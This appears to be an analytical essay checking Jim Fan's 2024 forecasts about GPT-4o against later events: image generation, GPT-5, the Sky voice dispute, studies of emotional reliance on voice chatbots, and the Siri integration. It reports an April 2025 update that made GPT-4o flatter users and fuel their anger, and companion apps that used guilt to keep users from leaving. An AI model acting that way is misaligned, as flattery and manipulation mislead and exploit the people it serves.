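OpenAI showed GPT-4o generating images in May 2024 but did not release the feature until March 2025. Until then, GPT-4o in ChatGPT rewrote the user's request in more detail and passed the text to DALL-E, a separate image generator. The two systems could not share their internal representations of an image, so a user's picture did not work well as a starting point. Instructions could also get lost between the two, and Lambert mentions elephants appearing in pictures after users had asked for no elephants.

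With the new feature, the model that read the conversation also produced the picture. According to the best guesses Lambert reports, GPT-4o generated a rough image piece by piece, from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then refined it. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, normally starting from pure noise. If these guesses are right, Depue's "multimodal token out" describes the rough image, and the diffusion model produced the final one.

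OpenAI later moved image generation to separately named models. In December 2025 it added a new dedicated image model to ChatGPT and sold it to developers as gpt-image-1.5. Users did not have to select a specific chat model to use it, according to OpenAI's *Narito na ang bagong ChatGPT Images* (2025), the Filipino edition of the announcement. When developers request images from GPT-5.5, it now calls a tool that generates them with a GPT Image model.

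This resembles the old arrangement with DALL-E, but the GPT Image models accept pictures as well as text and can edit what the user supplies. They may well be natively multimodal, but the hand-off means that OpenAI no longer relies on one network for everything it demonstrated in May 2024.

### Was GPT-4o an early GPT-5?

Fan had identified GPT-5 with the rumored multimodal model "Arrakis" and taken GPT-4o for an early checkpoint of it.

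The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI started work on Arrakis in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and dropped it by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* adds that the design was partly sparse, meaning that only part of the network processes any given input. OpenAI intended Arrakis to match GPT-4 rather than be its successor.

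The multimodal part of the rumor came from an anonymous leaker called FeltSteam, who said Arrakis could generate images and video and was due for release in 2024. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI might reuse work from Arrakis in Gobi, a planned multimodal model. Some of that work could have ended up in GPT-4o, but no public evidence shows that it did.

Fan attributed GPT-4o's modest name to strategy, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued in *GPT-4o hot take* that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had it. GPT-4o scored only a little higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and Marcus presumed that OpenAI had turned to new features because it did not know how to make a much more capable model. Interconnects offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI was saving the name GPT-5 for a model trained on a new supercomputer.

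OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost fifteen months later. Fan had also written that GPT-5 was unfinished, so the wait doesn't settle the argument. But Marcus's suggestion that progress might be reaching diminishing returns has not held up. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, scores rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2, both released within months of GPT-5.

The models that followed GPT-4o make Fan's checkpoint theory look weak. In September 2024 he noted that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was not multimodal. GPT-5 was a system of several models, with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) promoted the system's understanding of images and video but announced no speech or image output from GPT-5 itself. ChatGPT's voice feature kept using a model from the GPT-4o era for almost another year.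 If GPT-5 had been the finished version of GPT-4o, it would probably have included the abilities that made GPT-4o new.

In the price list, a low-detail image uses 85 tokens with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, but 70 with GPT-5. The difference may reflect a new way of encoding images, or only a new way of billing for them.

If The Information's sources were right, Fan was wrong to identify Arrakis as GPT-5, because OpenAI had abandoned Arrakis about a year before he wrote. He also expected GPT-5 to produce several kinds of data, but it did not do so at release. The checkpoint claim is unconfirmed and unlikely. OpenAI has not disclosed which weights it started from when it trained GPT-5, so it could have started from GPT-4o's weights and dropped the speech and image output.

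## The emotional assistant and its place on the phone

Fan saw GPT-4o's lively voice as a pivot to emotional AI that would take Character AI's market. He also expected the first company to secure a partnership with Apple to benefit greatly.

### *Her* and the Sky voice

In *OpenAI’s leap forward in human-like AI assistants underscores Apple’s growing peril*, Meyer (2024) compared GPT-4o to Samantha, the assistant in *Her*, because it was so realistic, but he meant this only partly as a compliment. Samantha leaves the protagonist at the end of the film, and Meyer worried that an assistant that has a realistic voice and can see its user could become very good at influencing them.

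Many people thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson in *Her*. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May 2024. The next day, Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice, Fortune (2024) reported. She also called for new legislation to protect individual rights, according to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024).

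OpenAI defended itself with a timeline in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). By its account, casting began on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The five chosen actors recorded in June and July. Altman first approached Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September, and asked again on 10 May 2024, three days before the GPT-4o launch. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, supports this timeline. The Post reviewed recordings of the Sky actor's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film.

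The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, but that might not have protected it in court. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler refused to let Ford use her voice in its advertisements, so Ford hired an impersonator. Midler sued and won on appeal. An intellectual property lawyer told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why Altman had contacted Johansson again just before the launch. Altman's post of the word "her" did not help OpenAI's case, nor did his naming *Her* as his favorite science fiction film the year before, as Fortune (2024) noted.

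Sky had been available in ChatGPT for almost eight months by then. The laughing, teasing delivery was new in the demonstration, which fits Fan's emphasis on personality. But he was probably wrong to see a sudden reversal of policy. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, told the Post that she had started developing ChatGPT's personality with a film director long before the voice auditions. They prepared an answer for users who asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, saying that in matters of the heart it was "a cheerleader not a participant".

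### Voice and emotional attachment

In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its GPT-4o system card that users might become emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI then studied the question with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers expected live speech to lead to more emotional use than text.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, looking for signs such as users seeking support or the assistant using pet names. Most signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But conversations through the old three-stage pipeline, which ChatGPT still offered, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than those with the new speech-to-speech model. That is evidence against the new technology being the cause, although users had had little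 time to get used to it. Users also chose whether to speak or type, and people who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that choice in a randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They asked everyone to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. For the engaging voice, they instructed the model to be more expressive in both intonation and word choice.

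| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Loneliness relative to text (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence relative to text (scale of 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Replies classified as empathetic | 47% | 29% | 43% |

The loneliness and dependence figures compare people with the same starting score and the same daily use. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, the opposite of what the film would suggest. Text users also disclosed more about themselves, possibly because typing is more private than speaking. But the differences are tiny, and the comparison is not fully random because the analysis adjusted for usage time, which voice itself increased.

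In every mode, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. The advantage of voice also faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and showed more compulsive use than heavy users of text. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were already getting lonelier may have talked more.

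The engaging voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest the voice model may have cut people off before they finished a thought, which would make this partly a turn-taking problem.

The trial can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one. Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could explain that. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design in which some people chat daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, while a comparison group plays word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming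 than the companion.

### GPT-4o's written personality

After the Sky dispute, the public controversies over GPT-4o's personality were mostly about its text. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

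Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later. Fan had described a company deciding to make its product more emotional, and the episode suggests that a company can also do this unintentionally by training on what users like.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

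*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what the protesters cared about than of how common their feelings were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorized about 57,000 posts. Roughly 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

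These users had lost the text model, but Advanced Voice Mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. The protests are therefore poor evidence that speech created the attachment. Some protesters may have listened to the text model through the older pipeline, but they were still hearing its written replies read aloud.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users a year earlier, and 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

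OpenAI acknowledged that users had liked GPT-4o's warmth and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models, which protesters had called cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have been reacting to some other change in style, or to losing a familiar companion.

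Fan was therefore right that a strong personality would matter a great deal to some ChatGPT users, but he was too quick to associate it with the voice.

### Character AI

Fan was right that ChatGPT had greater reach than companion chatbots. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 47% of participants already used ChatGPT's text mode at least a few times a week, while 72% had never used a companion chatbot.

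The products overlapped less than he thought. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 users of Advanced Voice Mode, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Most of the conversations they studied were neutral or practical. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, according to figures that Fang and colleagues cite. They put Character AI's traffic at 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume. Some companion apps also work harder to keep their users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six apps, in which five used guilt or similar tactics when people tried to say goodbye.

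Character AI did have problems later, but it isn't clear that ChatGPT caused them. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology. In November 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

### Three levels of integration with the iPhone

OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple first. In June 2024, four weeks after Fan's post, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission, and the feature arrived that December. The integration fell short of even the first of Fan's three levels, because Siri remained the assistant and ChatGPT ran on remote servers.

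At the first level, Fan imagined a small GPT-4o replacing Siri and running entirely on the phone. Apple kept the name Siri and rebuilt the assistant with models it developed with Google. Apple (2026) presented the new version, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it on 14 September.

Two of the five new models run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters, according to Apple. The other has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. The larger one is natively multimodal and gives Siri more expressive voices and better dictation. At the June announcement, the only iPhones that supported it were the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and the 17 Pro Max. The other three models run on servers, in a system Apple calls Private Cloud Compute.

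Fan had expected OpenAI to produce the phone's model by distillation. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explains that Apple trained its server models, which are not Gemini models, with its own data and then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models. If that data consists of the Google models' outputs, this is distillation, but into models in the cloud rather than on the phone.

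Fan's second level was a live feed from the camera or screen into the model, with support for neural codecs built into the chip. Siri AI works with pictures that the user chooses to share. On an iPhone, the user opens a Siri mode in the Camera app and taps the shutter button to share the camera's view. On an iPad, the feature is part of taking a screenshot, and on a Mac, the user presses a keyboard shortcut and selects something on the display. Siri can also answer questions about what is on the screen. Apple mentioned neither continuous video nor neural codecs in its announcement.

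Apple came closest to Fan's third level, an assistant that operates the phone. Siri AI can draft an email, edit and share a set of photos, or add a recipe to the Notes app after a conversation about a potluck. In the United States, it can split a restaurant bill through Apple Cash. Its system orchestrator gives it access to a search index of the user's content and a set of app actions, both of which stay on the device. In June 2024, Apple first showed a Siri that could act across apps, then confirmed in March 2025 that it would be late, according to PPC Land.

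Fan thought that such an agent could have a billion users "from the get-go". Siri AI started as a beta in English, on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models. Apple did not offer it in China or on iPhones in the European Union. Apple added more languages on 26 October.

Fan's comparison with Tesla, which learns from its customers' data, fits even less well. Apple designed its servers not to store users' personal data or make it available to anyone, including Apple. That rules out the most direct way to learn from use, though Apple may have others.

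### Whose distribution counts

Fan's forecast about Apple and his remark the next day about Google's distribution rest on the same reasoning but point to different winners. If reach matters most, the company that controls the phone is in a stronger position than the company that supplies its AI, because it can demote or replace the supplier.

OpenAI's experience with Apple fits the second forecast better, because being first did not give it a lasting hold on the iPhone. In the new Siri app, Siri is the default, and users can switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that code in iOS 27 would let Anthropic's Claude plug into Siri in the same way.

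Google won the more important role, but it is hard to call that a big win in Fan's sense. The models carry Apple's name, and people who use them are still using Siri. Apple's privacy rules also keep users' personal data from Google. The Apple arrangement doesn't give Google the direct relationship with users that it has through Android, Search and Gmail.

ChatGPT's growth is a problem for both forecasts. It reached 400 million weekly users in February 2025, only two months after the iPhone integration shipped, and OpenAI had no phone or operating system of its own. People will evidently seek out a product they want, even if their phone already has another assistant.

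OpenAI and Meta are now testing how far an agent can get in that position. Meyer warned in May 2024 that if other companies' assistants became iPhone users' agents, Apple's operating system would lose much of its value. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, has the advantage of Meta's billions of existing users. An agent that works through a person's accounts can book a table or answer a message without controlling the phone, but it still depends on Apple for the kind of access Siri has to the screen and other apps.
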